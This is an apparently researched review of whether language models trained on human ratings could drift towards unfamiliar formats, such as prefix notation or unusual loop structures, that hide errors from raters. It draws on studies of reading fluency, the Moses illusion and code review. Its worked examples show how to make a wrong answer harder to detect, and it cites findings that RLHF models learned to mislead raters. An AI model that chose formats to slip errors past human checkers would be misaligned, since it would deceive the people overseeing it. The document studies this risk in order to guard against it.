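# Unfamiliar output formats and the errors that human raters miss

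## Ratings, errors and unfamiliar formats

Developers turn a language model, a program that generates text, into an assistant partly by training it on people's judgements of its answers. A rater is a person who supplies such judgements, for training or for evaluation. When a rater mistakenly accepts a wrong answer, training can reward the model for producing it. How often raters make this mistake depends partly on the answer's format, which is its structure, notation, framing and layout, as opposed to what it claims. A model trained on ratings might therefore learn to present flawed answers in formats that raters have little practice checking, where errors are harder to find.

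No known study has tested this possibility in full, by training a model on ratings and isolating an unfamiliar format as the reason raters missed errors. The available evidence covers only parts of it and comes from experiments on readers, code reviewers and people who check proofs, and from experiments on models trained for human approval.

### How a rating becomes a reward

The standard method of training on judgements is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). An early account, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), describes the steps for training a model to summarise Reddit posts. The researchers first sampled several summaries of each post, some from the current model and some from other sources, and showed them in pairs to raters, who picked the better one. They then trained a reward model, a separate model that scores summaries, to predict those choices. The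 difference between two scores represents the log odds that a rater prefers one summary to the other, so a lead of one point means odds of about 2.7 to 1. Finally, the language model wrote new summaries, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model to make high-scoring summaries more likely. The researchers could repeat the cycle with fresh samples.

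The preferred answer in these steps need not be true. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that the chosen answer is often only better than the alternatives shown, and that every answer in a comparison may be wrong. After a model's initial training on large amounts of text, developers now combine RLHF with imitation of good answers and with reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the result. They still use human judgements where no such check exists, and Lambert reports that leading laboratories still treat their preference data as a competitive advantage.

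Three different quantities are at work here, and Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, keep them apart:

- **True correctness** is what the developer wants. Experts without a time limit might establish it, or a thorough set of tests, but usually at too great a cost for large-scale training.
- **The human rating** is the verdict of an individual with limited time, who may take shortcuts and overlook subtle errors.
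- **The training reward** is the number that the algorithm actually raises. It is usually the score of a reward model, because asking a person about every new answer would cost too much.

The training reward can be far removed from any human rater. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a published recipe for this later stage of training, uses an existing open reward model and only the prompts from a public collection of human preferences. Its developers gathered no new ratings, and the reward model alone scored the answers that their model wrote during training.

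A model can get a high score for a bad answer in two ways. The reward model may overrate an answer that a person would reject at a glance, such as a barely readable summary that scores well on an automatic measure. Developers will probably notice this if they look at a few samples. Or people may overrate the answer too, in which case looking at samples helps much less. An error hidden by an unfamiliar format would be of the second kind. But RLHF will reinforce the error only if the reward model also scores the answer highly, either because it learned the raters' mistakes or because it makes similar ones itself.

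### What makes a format unfamiliar

Lambert uses "format" for the way an answer is structured, with lists and line breaks as the usual examples. Here the word also covers notation and framing. Replacing the running total in a cost estimate with a web of boxes that refer to one another changes its structure. Writing `+ 30 60` instead of 30 + 60 changes the notation. Presenting a comparison of two loans as a game between borrower and bank, in which each payment is a move, changes the framing. None of these changes has to alter what the answer claims.

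Larkin and Simon (1987), in *Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words*, call two representations informationally equivalent if readers can infer the same things from both. They are computationally equivalent only if, in addition, any inference that is quick and easy to draw from one is also quick and easy to draw from the other. An answer rewritten in an unfamiliar format contains the same information, but readers can't draw inferences from it as quickly or easily.

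How much harder an unfamiliar format is to read depends on the reader. Larkin and Simon describe reading as applying stored rules that are triggered by matching patterns, so readers can't use what they know when the page presents the pattern in another form. They give the example of Serbian and Croatian, which are nearly the same language. They say that Serbs, who are used to Cyrillic, and Croats, who are used to Roman letters, read each other's newspapers only with great difficulty. They offer no measurements, and the claim is surely too strong for the many Serbs who read both alphabets. A better example is someone who reads Russian in Cyrillic and English in Roman letters but still struggles with Russian in Roman letters, having never practised that combination. Similarly, a programmer who reads operator-first notation every day in Lisp may be slow to check a travel problem written in it.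 Practice would presumably remove the difficulty, but the reader would have to learn a new set of rules.

An unfamiliar format is one the rater has little practice checking, so no single list of such formats applies to every rater.

Attractive formatting is a separate issue from unfamiliar formatting. Headings, bullet points and bold type may raise an answer's rating, and Lambert lists formatting habits and wordiness among the known biases in preference data. But most raters see bullet points every day, so if a tidy list earns undeserved approval, the reason is probably that raters like it, rather than that they can't follow the argument. A polished table full of strange symbols could have both effects, and an experiment would have to separate them.

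Some content is also hard in any format. *Undesirable Difficulty Effects in the Learning of High-Element Interactivity Materials* (Chen, Castro-Alonso and colleagues, 2018) divides the load on a learner's working memory into an intrinsic part, which comes from the material, and an extraneous part, which comes from how it is presented. Both depend on what the learner already knows. To solve 2x + 5 = 3, a novice may have to hold more than a dozen connected elements in mind, while an expert retrieves the equation and its solution as a single element. The paper is about learning, not error detection, but the division also applies to raters. If they miss more errors in a long proof in unusual notation than in a short argument in prose, the notation may not be the cause. A fair test compares the same argument, with the same error, in both formats.

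### One error in two notations

A small problem shows what such a comparison looks like. A car travels 60 km out at 30 km/h and returns over the same 60 km at 60 km/h. What is its average speed for the whole trip? A tempting wrong answer reads, in plain prose:

> The car goes out at 30 km/h and comes back at 60 km/h. The average of the two speeds is 45, so the average speed for the whole trip is 45 km/h.

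The right answer is 40 km/h. The car takes two hours to go out and one hour to come back, so it covers 120 km in three hours. The average of 30 and 60 gives the two speeds equal weight, although the car spends twice as long at the lower one.

Here is the same wrong answer in prefix notation, which puts each operator before the numbers it acts on:

> Let `p` = 30 be the outward speed and `q` = 60 the return speed, both in km/h. Define `M x y` as `/ + x y 2`. The average speed for the whole trip is `M p q` = `/ + 30 60 2` = `/ 90 2` = 45 km/h.

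The prefix version contains everything in the prose version, and the arithmetic is sound in both, but a rater has to do more work to notice the error. In prose, the phrase "the average of the two speeds" may be enough to remind a rater of a well-known trap. In the prefix version, the rater has to go back to the definition of `M`, translate it into "add the two and halve", and only then ask whether that is the right thing to do with speeds. Larkin and Simon argue that a change of representation mainly affects how readers search for and recognise information, and has much less effect on the inference that follows. That fits this case, because the objection is the same as before once the rater sees that `M` is a simple average.

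The notation also puts correct answers at a disadvantage. If the distance each way, `L`, is 60 kilometres, the correct calculation is `/ + L L + / L p / L q`, which comes to `/ 120 3`, or 40. Someone who rarely reads prefix notation may well find this line more suspicious than the wrong one.

### Counting the errors that raters miss

Two rates together describe how the change of notation affects a rater. The missed-error rate, which many papers call the false positive rate, is the share of wrong answers that the rater accepts. The approval rate for correct answers is the share of correct answers that the rater accepts. Both matter because a rater could approve every correct answer by accepting everything, or miss no errors by rejecting everything.

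Signal detection theory, which psychologists first applied to perception, combines the two rates to separate a rater's skill from leniency. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999) explain in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* that it applies wherever someone must tell two kinds of thing apart, such as when inspecting factory goods for faults. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) apply it to people who check an AI assistant's work in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*. In rating, the signal is a wrong answer. H is the share of wrong answers that the rater rejects (one minus the missed-error rate), and F is the share of right answers that the rater rejects (one minus the approval rate for correct answers).

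The theory supposes that each answer gives the rater some impression of wrongness, and that the rater rejects the answer when the impression passes a threshold. Wrong answers give stronger impressions on average, but the two distributions overlap. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between their centres in units of their spread:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A d′ of zero means that the rater cannot tell wrong answers from right ones. The criterion, c, gives the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the two centres:

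c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

A positive c means that the rater leans towards accepting, and a negative c means a lean towards rejecting.

The figures in the table are invented, to show how the formulas work. No experiment produced them.

| Invented case | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers accepted | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar format | 30% | 90% | 0.70 | 0.10 | 1.81 | 0.38 |
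| Unfamiliar format | 50% | 80% | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.84 | 0.42 |
| Familiar format, more lenient rater | 50% | 96.5% | 0.50 | 0.035 | 1.81 | 0.91 |

In the familiar format, z(0.70) is 0.52 and z(0.10) is −1.28, so d′ is about 1.81. In the unfamiliar format, d′ falls to about 0.84 while c barely changes. The rater is about as ready to reject as before but worse at choosing what to reject. The lenient rater in the last row misses just as many errors, but because the threshold for rejecting is higher, with sensitivity unchanged.

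A shifted threshold and a loss of sensitivity need different remedies. Stanislaw and Todorov mention factory inspectors who catch fewer faulty items as a shift wears on, usually because their threshold moves rather than because they see less well. Measures to restore sensitivity would not help them. With unfamiliar formats, a developer could make the opposite mistake and adjust the threshold when the problem is sensitivity. If the developer urged the rater in the middle row to be stricter until the missed-error rate was back at 30%, with d′ still at 0.84, that rater would approve only about 62% of correct answers.

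An experiment on model judges (language models that do a rater's job) indicates that a change of presentation need not lower sensitivity. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five models accept or reject restaurant recommendations. They varied the account of checking steps that came with each recommendation but kept the evidence the same. The judges caught between 99% and 100% of the errors throughout, but with longer accounts the most susceptible judge went from wrongly rejecting 58% of correct recommendations to rejecting 96%. The researchers read this as a shift in the criterion. Judges that reject nearly everything will catch nearly every error, but in 98% of the catches the judge named the requirement that the recommendation violated, which suggests that it had detected the error. However, the evidence against each wrong answer was always visible in ordinary language,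 so the result bears more on suspicion than on errors that are hard to see.

The formulas also assume that both distributions are bell-shaped and equally wide. If they are not, the formulas do not cleanly separate sensitivity from the criterion. Accept-or-reject verdicts are not enough to test this assumption, so raters would have to give graded judgements, such as how confident they are that an answer is wrong.

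Training can favour formats in which raters are worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, even if the model has no intention to deceive. Reinforcement learning makes whatever went with a high score more frequent. A model that cannot solve the average-speed problem and answers 45 could still drift towards prefix notation if the score it gained there on wrong answers outweighed the score it lost on right ones. It would not need to represent the rater, or the fact that 45 is wrong. Wen and colleagues call the misleading answers in their study "unintended" in a different sense, meaning that the developers did not ask for them. After fairly ordinary RLHF, raters in that study accepted more of the model's wrong answers than before, though the study did not vary format separately from content.

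## Ease of reading and the detection of errors

An answer in an unfamiliar format usually feels harder to read, and psychologists have long studied how that feeling affects judgement. Processing fluency is their term for how easily someone takes in information. *Of fluency, beauty, and truth* (Schwarz, 2018) separates perceptual fluency, which depends on things like typeface and contrast, from conceptual fluency, which depends on how easily a reader can work out the meaning and connect it with what they already know. According to Schwarz, the two feel much the same. People quickly notice that a text is hard to read but are poor at telling whether the cause is bad lighting, their own tiredness or an incoherent argument.

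An answer that is hard to read could affect error detection in two opposite ways. Raters could trust it less, check it more carefully and miss fewer errors. Or deciphering the page could take up attention they need for checking the argument, so that they miss more errors.

Signal detection theory helps to distinguish distrust of an unfamiliar format from changes in how carefully raters check answers. Simple distrust would shift the criterion, c, towards rejection, so raters would reject more correct answers as well as more wrong ones. More careful checking would raise sensitivity, d′, and a shortage of attention would lower it.

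### Easy reading and judged truth

People tend to rate a statement as more truthful if they have seen or heard it before, which psychologists call the truth effect. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) covers 182 studies with 31,184 participants. A common explanation is that repetition makes a statement easier to process and that people take this ease as a sign of truth. If so, anything else that makes reading easier should have the same effect.

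In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) asked 229 undergraduates to judge whether 32 statements, such as "Osorno is in Chile", were true. The statements appeared on a white screen, some in colours the researchers classed as highly visible (blue or red) and others in colours they classed as moderately visible (green, yellow or light blue). The students judged the moderately visible statements true at chance level and the highly visible ones true significantly more often than chance.

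The effect was small, about an eighth of a standard deviation, or roughly a quarter of the typical effect of repetition. It is also an effect on belief, which differs from catching errors, because someone slightly less inclined to say "true" to anything in pale print will reject more true statements as well as more false ones.

More recently, Aktepe and Heck (2025) found no such effect in the two online experiments they report in *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*. Participants read the high-contrast statements faster, so the colours did change how easy the text was to read. But neither the contrast nor a sudden change in contrast affected how true the statements seemed. After combining their data with data from earlier studies, they concluded that the effect may be less robust than psychologists had thought.

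Even when ease of reading affects judged truth, the direction of the effect can change. *Reversing the Truth Effect* describes three experiments on the idea that people rely on fluency because they have learned that true statements tend to be easier to process. When a learning phase taught participants the opposite relationship, the truth effect reversed. What they learned from colour contrast also carried over to statements that were easy to process because of repetition. Raters who got feedback on their mistakes could presumably learn a similar rule and become more suspicious of the formats that had led them to make mistakes.

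### The Moses question

Experiments on misleading questions come closer to a rater's job, because the reader has to notice an error. The best-known question is "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?" Most people answer "two", although they know that Noah took the animals. Erickson and Mattson described this effect, called the Moses illusion, in 1981. According to *Moses, money, and multiple-choice*, they warned participants that some questions might be distorted, but those who had the relevant knowledge still gave the mistaken answer 52.3% of the time across four distorted questions.

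Song and Schwarz (2008), in *Fluency and the Detection of Misleading Questions*, describe the best-supported explanation of the Moses illusion as a two-stage check. Readers first compare the question roughly with what they know, and inspect it closely only if they notice a mismatch. Moses is similar enough to Noah to pass the first stage, since both are Old Testament figures who received commands from God involving water. If Nixon replaces Moses in the question, the illusion disappears. Song and Schwarz reasoned that a hard-to-read typeface would make the question feel less familiar, so more people would go on to the second stage.

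Their first experiment had 32 undergraduates. The instructions warned that some questions might be ill-formed, gave an example, and told participants to answer "can't say" to any such question. Each student then answered two questions, either in black Arial or in grey Brush Script, a typeface that imitates handwriting. The first was a sound question about which country is famous for cuckoo clocks, chocolate, banks and pocket knives. The second was the Moses question. In the second experiment, 60 undergraduates answered a similar pair, with the Moses question replaced by one about what swallowed Joshua in the biblical story. (It was Jonah.)

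The hard-to-read typeface helped people notice the false premise. In the first experiment, the share who answered "two" fell from 88% to 53%, and the share who correctly answered "can't say" rose from 6% to 40%. But the share who answered "Switzerland" to the question without a false premise also fell from 88% to 53%. The pattern was weaker in the second experiment, where the differences on the question without a false premise were not statistically significant.

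Song and Schwarz did not report d′ or c, but their counts are complete enough to calculate both roughly. In the table, "first answer" means the answer that comes to mind at once, which is "two", "whale" or "fish" for the distorted questions and "Switzerland" for the undistorted one. Any other response, including "don't know", counts as a rejection.

| Experiment and typeface | First answer, distorted question | First answer, sound question | d′ | c |
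|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, easy | 15 of 17 | 15 of 17 | 0 | 1.19 |
| 1, hard | 8 of 15 | 8 of 15 | 0 | 0.08 |
| 2, easy | 14 of 30 | 19 of 30 | 0.42 | 0.13 |
| 2, hard | 7 of 30 | 15 of 30 | 0.73 | −0.36 |

By this scoring, the readers in the first experiment only became more cautious. Whichever typeface they saw, they gave their first answer to the distorted question exactly as often as to the sound one, so sensitivity stayed at zero while the criterion moved a long way towards rejecting. The criterion moved in the same direction in the second experiment. Sensitivity also rose slightly, but with 30 people in each group, chance alone could produce a much larger rise.

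The result looks different if only "can't say" counts as a rejection. Nobody in either experiment gave that response to the sound question, so F is zero and the formula for d′ gives no finite value. The usual correction adds half a response to each count and one to each total. With it, d′ rises from 0.53 in the easy typeface to 1.63 in the hard one in the first experiment, and from 1.44 to 1.90 in the second. On this scoring, the hard typeface made readers better at telling the flawed question from the sound one, because more of them rejected the flawed one.

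The right scoring depends on the rater's task. A rater who only has to accept or reject an answer can reject it out of vague unease, as in the table, but one who must say what is wrong with it has to find the error. Both sets of figures are weak evidence, however. Each person saw only one question of each kind, and the two questions differed in subject as well as in soundness, so the absolute values of d′ mean little and only the change between typefaces is of interest.

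Attempts to repeat the result have had mixed success. *Replication of Study 1 by Song & Schwartz (2008, Social Cognition)* (Kwon, 2024) reports a preregistered online version with 52 people, one of whom was excluded for lacking the necessary biblical knowledge. In the easy typeface, 92% answered "two", compared with 69% in the hard one. Only 12% of the hard-typeface group wrote "can't say", but 27% gave some sign of having noticed the problem, compared with 4% of the easy-typeface group. The hard typeface did not reduce accuracy on the question without an error, which 50% answered correctly in the easy typeface and 58% in the hard one. The hard typeface may therefore have improved discernment, though the sample was very small.

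A much larger attempt, described in *Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems* (Meyer, Frederick and colleagues, 2015), failed. In it, 539 people waiting for fireworks in Boston answered the Moses question. With the normal typeface 69% answered "two", compared with 66% with the hard one, a difference well within chance. Unlike Song and Schwarz, Meyer and colleagues did not warn people to look out for malformed questions. A hard typeface may help only readers who are already looking for errors, as raters should be, but no experiment here varied both the warning and the typeface.

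### The dispute over hard-to-read fonts

The Moses experiments were part of a larger argument about whether difficulty makes people think. The most famous evidence came from *Overcoming Intuition* (2007), in which Alter, Oppenheimer and colleagues gave 40 Princeton students the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of three short problems that each have a tempting wrong answer. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Ten cents comes to mind as the price of the ball, but the answer is five. Students who read the test in a normal typeface solved 1.90 problems on average, and those who read it in small, grey italics solved 2.45. The paper proposed that readers mistook the difficulty of reading for difficulty in the problems, and so thought harder.

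Meyer and colleagues pooled this experiment with 16 attempts to repeat it. The 3,657 people who saw a normal typeface solved 1.43 problems on average, and the 3,710 who saw a hard-to-read one solved 1.42. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of the hard typeface ran from 0.06 fewer problems solved to 0.05 more. Only the original experiment found a significant benefit, and all of it came from one problem, about machines that make widgets. In the hard typeface, 16 of 20 students solved that problem, against 4 of 20 in the normal one. Since about half of another 300 Princeton students solved it, the group with the normal typeface had probably done unusually badly by chance.

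Alter and colleagues later proposed that a hard typeface helps only people of high ability, who have more to gain from further thought. Meyer and colleagues found no sign of this in Yale students, or when they compared people by their scores on an intelligence test or a college entrance test. They also looked at 2,145 people who solved all three problems once told that the tempting answers were wrong, and who therefore had the ability to benefit from a warning. Before the hint, these people had solved an average of 2.46 problems in the normal typeface and 2.45 in the hard one.

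The hard-to-read typeface slowed people down, from about 50 seconds to 53 in the four experiments that recorded times. They may have spent the extra seconds reading the words or wondering why the test was printed that way, but their answers got neither better nor noticeably worse. These data therefore count equally against the idea that a hard-to-read typeface prompts careful thought and the idea that it drains attention, at least for problems of a few lines.

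Studies of other tasks have mostly found no benefit either. The 2007 paper also reported that a hard typeface improved performance on syllogisms, which are short logical arguments, when the believable answer was wrong. FORRT's *Overcoming intuition*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, reports that a large replication in the Many Labs 2 project found a difference of 0.03 standard deviations in the opposite direction to the original effect of 0.64. *Disfluent fonts do not help people to solve math and non-math problems* (Sirota, Theodoropoulou and Juanchich, 2020) found no benefit for either kind of problem, regardless of people's skill with numbers.

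A few positive findings remain. *A hard-to-read font reduces the framing effect in a large sample* (Korn, Ries and colleagues, 2018) examines the tendency to choose differently when the same outcomes are described as gains or as losses. The researchers found no reliable effect of typeface among 158 people in a laboratory or 271 online, but a hard-to-read typeface reduced this tendency in a preregistered online study of 732. Meyer and colleagues also found that one made people slightly less likely to bet on the favourite in American football (60.0% against 61.5%), but the difference vanished when they phrased the question in other ways.

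Díaz-Lago and Matute (2019), in *A hard to read font reduces the causality bias*, report the most interesting result for error detection, because they checked whether readers had merely become more negative. They asked 116 students to read 40 medical records, in Arial or in a hard-to-read script typeface, and then to rate from 0 to 100 how well a fictitious drug had worked. For some students the drug was useless, since 15 of the 20 treated patients recovered and so did 15 of the 20 untreated patients. For the others it worked, and only 3 of the 20 untreated patients recovered.

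Students who read in Arial rated the useless drug about 3 points below the effective one, while those who read in the hard typeface rated it 21 points below. The hard typeface lowered ratings of the useless drug by about 12 points without significantly changing ratings of the effective one, which is what we would expect if it made students more discerning. But typeface had no discernible effect in a later experiment with 100 people, nor did the contrast between text and background in another with 200, although participants in both did find the harder version harder to read.

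Hard-to-read print slows people slightly and may sometimes make them less inclined to go with their first thought. The evidence that it helps them find errors is weak, so a developer would be unwise to rely on it.

### A meaningless equation

Unfamiliar notation can make text look more learned as well as harder to read, whereas the fonts in the font experiments only make it harder to read. For *The nonsense math effect*, Eriksson (2012) recruited 200 people online who had postgraduate degrees and experience of reading research reports. Each of them rated the quality of the research in two abstracts on a scale from 0 to 100. The abstracts came from well-cited papers, one in evolutionary anthropology about food sharing in a foraging society and one in sociology about the job prospects of people with criminal records.

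Eriksson added a sentence to one of the two abstracts, chosen at random for each reader. The sentence introduced a mathematical model "to describe sequential effects" and included an equation, which in Eriksson's journal version reads roughly TPP = T₀ − fT₀d<sub>f</sub>² − fTPd<sub>f</sub>. Both the sentence and the equation came from an unrelated paper on reaction times. Neither abstract mentioned sequential effects or anything else the symbols could stand for.

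On average, people rated an abstract 4.7 points higher when it had the equation. The advantage varied a good deal with the reader's field:

| Field of degree | Readers | Average advantage of the abstract with the equation |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | 6.6 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 |

The advantage was statistically significant in the last two groups. With only 16 readers, the medical figure is almost uninformative, since the data are consistent with either a loss of 5 points or a gain of 11. Experience of reading research did not reduce the effect. It was at least as strong in the most experienced readers, with over 100 reports behind them, as in those with 10 to 100.

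The nonsensical passage raised the rated quality of the work among the readers least likely to be able to check it, which is the opposite of what the warning account predicts. If these readers noticed any difficulty, they seem to have attributed it to the sophistication of the research or to their own lack of training. Eriksson cites a similar experiment in which Weisberg and colleagues added irrelevant neuroscience to explanations of psychological findings. Non-experts found the padded explanations more satisfying, while neuroscientists found them no better or even worse.

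The extra sentence claimed that the researchers had also developed a model, so readers may have given credit for the additional work rather than for the impenetrable symbols. A version that mentioned the model in plain words, without the equation, would have separated the two explanations. Eriksson also notes that people with scientific degrees may differ from the others in more than mathematical training, so the experiment doesn't show that the training protected them. Finally, the readers were judging overall quality and weren't told to look for mistakes, so a rater who has to check each step of an answer might be harder to impress.

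The experiment is still closer to the case of an unfamiliar format than the font studies are, because readers had to understand the difficult part to judge the work.

### Why a hard font is a poor stand-in for a new notation

A hard-to-read typeface makes letters harder to recognise, but it doesn't change the sentence or the steps needed to check it. If the wrong answer to the average-speed problem appeared in grey Brush Script, the telltale phrase "the average of the two speeds" would take a moment longer to read, but it would still be there. The prefix version removes that cue and adds steps to the check.

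The two kinds of difficulty also arise at different times. A hard typeface slows readers mostly before they start checking, by about three seconds in the experiments that Meyer and colleagues pooled. A new notation remains difficult throughout, because the rater has to translate and check at once, and both use working memory. The prediction that difficulty uses up attention is therefore more plausible for notation than for typefaces. This is an inference from how the tasks differ, since none of the font experiments tested it.

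Unfamiliar notation is also less certain to put raters on their guard. Song and Schwarz expect the effect of a hard-to-read typeface to fade when readers recognise it as the source of their difficulty, because they then stop treating the difficulty as a sign that something is wrong with the content. Raters might likewise attribute their difficulty to not being used to the notation. Short formulas can also look clean and be easy to skim, so a rater who doesn't try to follow them may feel little difficulty.

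Changes to the structure of a question can have larger effects than changes of typeface. In a second experiment, Erickson and Mattson turned their misleading questions into statements for people to judge true or false, and moved the critical name to the front, as in "Moses took two animals of each kind on the Ark". *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* reports that mistaken responses fell to 26.5%, about half the rate in the first experiment. It is unclear how much of the improvement came from the new word order and how much from the new task. But the words were as easy to read as before, and the change was in where readers directed their attention. A new format for an answer could draw attention away from an error just as easily as towards one.

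## Bugs in code that breaks familiar conventions

In code review, one programmer reads another's proposed change, usually called a pull request, before it goes into the shared program. This is closer to a rater's task than answering a trick question is, because finding mistakes is part of a reviewer's job. Programmers can also write the same computation in many ways, so a researcher can change how the code looks without changing the bug.

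### How a reviewer notices a bug

Détienne, in *Expert Programming Knowledge*, describes a theory that experienced programmers don't work out every piece of code from scratch, because they recognise fragments they have met many times before, such as a loop that adds up a list. Psychologists call the stored pattern a schema. Once a programmer recognises a fragment, the schema leads them to expect certain things in the rest of it. Détienne asked experienced programmers to read Pascal programs one instruction at a time and say what they thought was coming. From a whole-number variable named `I` they inferred a loop, and from `I:=1` they inferred that `I:=I+1` would follow.

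Reviewers can find bugs by noticing where code departs from a familiar pattern. Since the departure may be harmless, they then have to run the code or trace it, working out by hand what it does with particular values. Tracing can also find bugs they had no reason to suspect, but it is slow, and few reviewers will do it for every line.

The Python function below is meant to add up a list of prices. Python numbers the items in a list from 0, so the first price is `prices[0]`.

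```python
def total(prices):
    s = 0
    for i in range(1, len(prices)):
        s = s + prices[i]
    return s
```

The loop starts at index 1, so it skips the first price. Programmers call this an off-by-one error. People who regularly write Python have seen many loops that begin `for i in range(len(prices))`, so the extra `1` looks wrong to them before they work out what it does.

Here is the same mistake in a less usual structure:

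```python
def total(prices):
    s, k = 0, len(prices)
    while k > 1:
        k = k - 1
        s = s + prices[k]
    return s
```

The two functions return the same number for every list. For prices of 5, 7 and 8, both return 15 instead of 20. But the `1` doesn't look out of place in the second function, because few readers are used to loops that count down and lower `k` before using it. Most people would have to trace the loop to find out whether it should stop at 1 or at 0. `k` starts at 3, falls to 2 (add 8) and then to 1 (add 7), and the loop ends without adding the 5.

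A reviewer who traces both functions should find the bug in both, but one who relies on recognizing familiar patterns will probably find it only in the `for` loop. The corrected countdown, with `k > 0`, takes just as much tracing, so a hurried reviewer may also object to correct code. A code formatter wouldn't help, because it would tidy the spacing and leave the loop counting down.

### Experts and unconventional programs

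*Empirical Studies of Programming Knowledge* (Soloway and Ehrlich, 1984) provides the classic evidence that experts depend on convention. It proposes that expert programmers know both programming plans, which are stock fragments such as the running total above, and rules of programming discourse, which are conventions about how to write and combine the plans. A program can break these rules and still run correctly. For example, the rules say that a variable's name should reflect what it does, and that programmers should use IF for a step that can happen only once and WHILE for a step that may repeat.

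In one task from a programming study, novices and more advanced programmers saw short programs with a line missing, some of which followed conventions while others broke them. Participants weren't told what the programs were for and had to fill in the line they thought completed each one best. The advanced programmers got 61% right overall and the novices 48%. Unconventional code lowered the advanced programmers' scores much more than the novices', and on those programs the advanced group did no better. *Using Students as Experimental Subjects in Software Engineering Research* (2015) lists the study's participants as 94 novice students, 45 advanced students and 41 people from industry.

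In another task, expert programmers tried to reproduce programs from memory. The conventional and unconventional versions differed in only two lines, and the experts recalled those lines sooner in the conventional version. Détienne cites a similar, older finding that experts remember programs better than novices do unless the lines are jumbled.

According to Détienne, the experts in the missing-line task tended to mistakenly supply the conventional line even in programs that broke convention, much as people answer "two" to the Moses question. This suggests that a reviewer may miss a bug by mistaking a strange structure for a familiar one and no longer reading closely, as well as by failing to recognise the structure. Code that looks almost normal could therefore hide a bug as effectively as code that looks bizarre.

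However, Soloway and Ehrlich measured comprehension, not bug finding, and their unconventional programs had no bugs. A programmer who guesses a missing line wrongly might still find a bug in a complete program by tracing it. Détienne also describes a rival theory, supported by some evidence, that programmers first work out the order in which the steps run and only later what the steps are for. If reviewers mostly read this way, unusual code built from simple loops and branches should cause them less trouble than Soloway and Ehrlich's results suggest.

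### Small patterns that people misread

Much smaller departures from plain code can also mislead readers. In *Understanding misunderstandings in source code*, Gopstein, Iannacone and colleagues (2017) extracted tiny patterns, which they called atoms of confusion, from code already known to be confusing. In an experiment, 73 participants misjudged the behavior of snippets containing these patterns more often than that of plainer snippets that did the same thing.

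One of the patterns is implicit type conversion, where the language changes one kind of value into another without an explicit instruction in the code. In C, for example, storing 2.9 in a whole-number variable leaves 2. Another is the conditional operator, which chooses between two values in a single expression. `x = a > b ? a : b` sets `x` to the larger of `a` and `b`, as an ordinary IF with two branches could.

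*Atoms of Confusion in Java* (2021) reports an earlier experiment repeated in Java with 132 computer science students. When a code pattern had an effect, students were 2.7 to 56 times more likely to make mistakes. They were novices, so the upper figure in particular may not apply to professional reviewers.

These experiments test format more fairly than Soloway and Ehrlich's, because the two snippets in a pair do exactly the same thing. But they don't measure how many bugs people miss. Someone who misreads a line may accept a bug or object to correct code, and a count of misreadings doesn't separate the two.

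*Prevalence of Confusing Code in Software Projects* (2018) examined 14 popular C and C++ projects and found one of these patterns about every 23 lines on average. It also found a strong correlation between the patterns and bug fixes, although both might be more common in difficult parts of a program. Programmers evidently see these patterns all the time, so seeing a format often may not be enough to make it easy to check. They may also need practice working out what the code does and a way to learn when they were wrong.

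Experiments have found that vague names such as `result`, single letters without context and unclear abbreviations also slow programmers down when they try to understand code or find a bug. Slower reviewers don't necessarily miss more bugs, but they probably do when their time is fixed, as it is for many raters.

The distance between the relevant lines may matter more than how strange each one looks. Some bugs are visible only to a reader who compares code in several places. *First Come First Served* (Fregnan, Braz and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment by Baum and colleagues in which reviewers with more working memory found more of these bugs. Working memory was only weakly linked to finding other kinds of bug. A model that split a simple calculation among several small functions could therefore turn a bug that anyone might spot into one that takes a good memory to find, even though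 every line would look ordinary.

### The order of the files

Fregnan and colleagues' experiment kept the code and the bugs the same and changed only the order of the files. Review tools usually list the files in a pull request alphabetically, and most reviewers start at the top. The researchers wrote a change to a Java program that covered five files of 44 to 63 lines each, and put one bug in the first file and another in the last. They swapped those two files for about half of the 106 participants. They asked for an ordinary review and didn't mention the bugs.

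One bug was a wrong boundary. A comment in the code said that customers at membership levels 2 to 4 get a 10% discount, but the program tested for a level greater than 2, so customers at level 2 got no discount. The other bug was a missing `break` in Java code that chose a shipping charge by country. Each branch had to end with `break` to stop the program from continuing into the next one. The UK branch had none, so UK customers paid the UK charge multiplied by the default charge.

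| Bug | Found when its file came first | Found when its file came last |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong boundary | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| Missing `break` | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |

Moving the wrong boundary from the first file to the last raised the missed-error rate from 39% to 64%. For the missing `break`, the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.35).

A rough calculation from the counts suggests that the difference between the two effects could easily be chance, so it is weak evidence that the kind of bug explains the null result. The kind of bug could still matter, since the missing `break` interrupts a pattern that repeats on the same screen, whereas a reviewer can notice the wrong boundary only by comparing the code with the comment. Combining the bugs may be more informative, because every participant had one in the first file and one in the last. Of the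 50 people who found exactly one bug, 34 found the one in the first file and 16 found the one in the last.

The likely reason is that participants paid less attention to the last file, which was on their screens for 6.1 minutes on average, compared with 8.6 for the first. Most didn't notice the effect, and about three-quarters said the position of the bugs had made no difference to them. The counts don't include false alarms, so we can calculate a missed-error rate from them but not d′.

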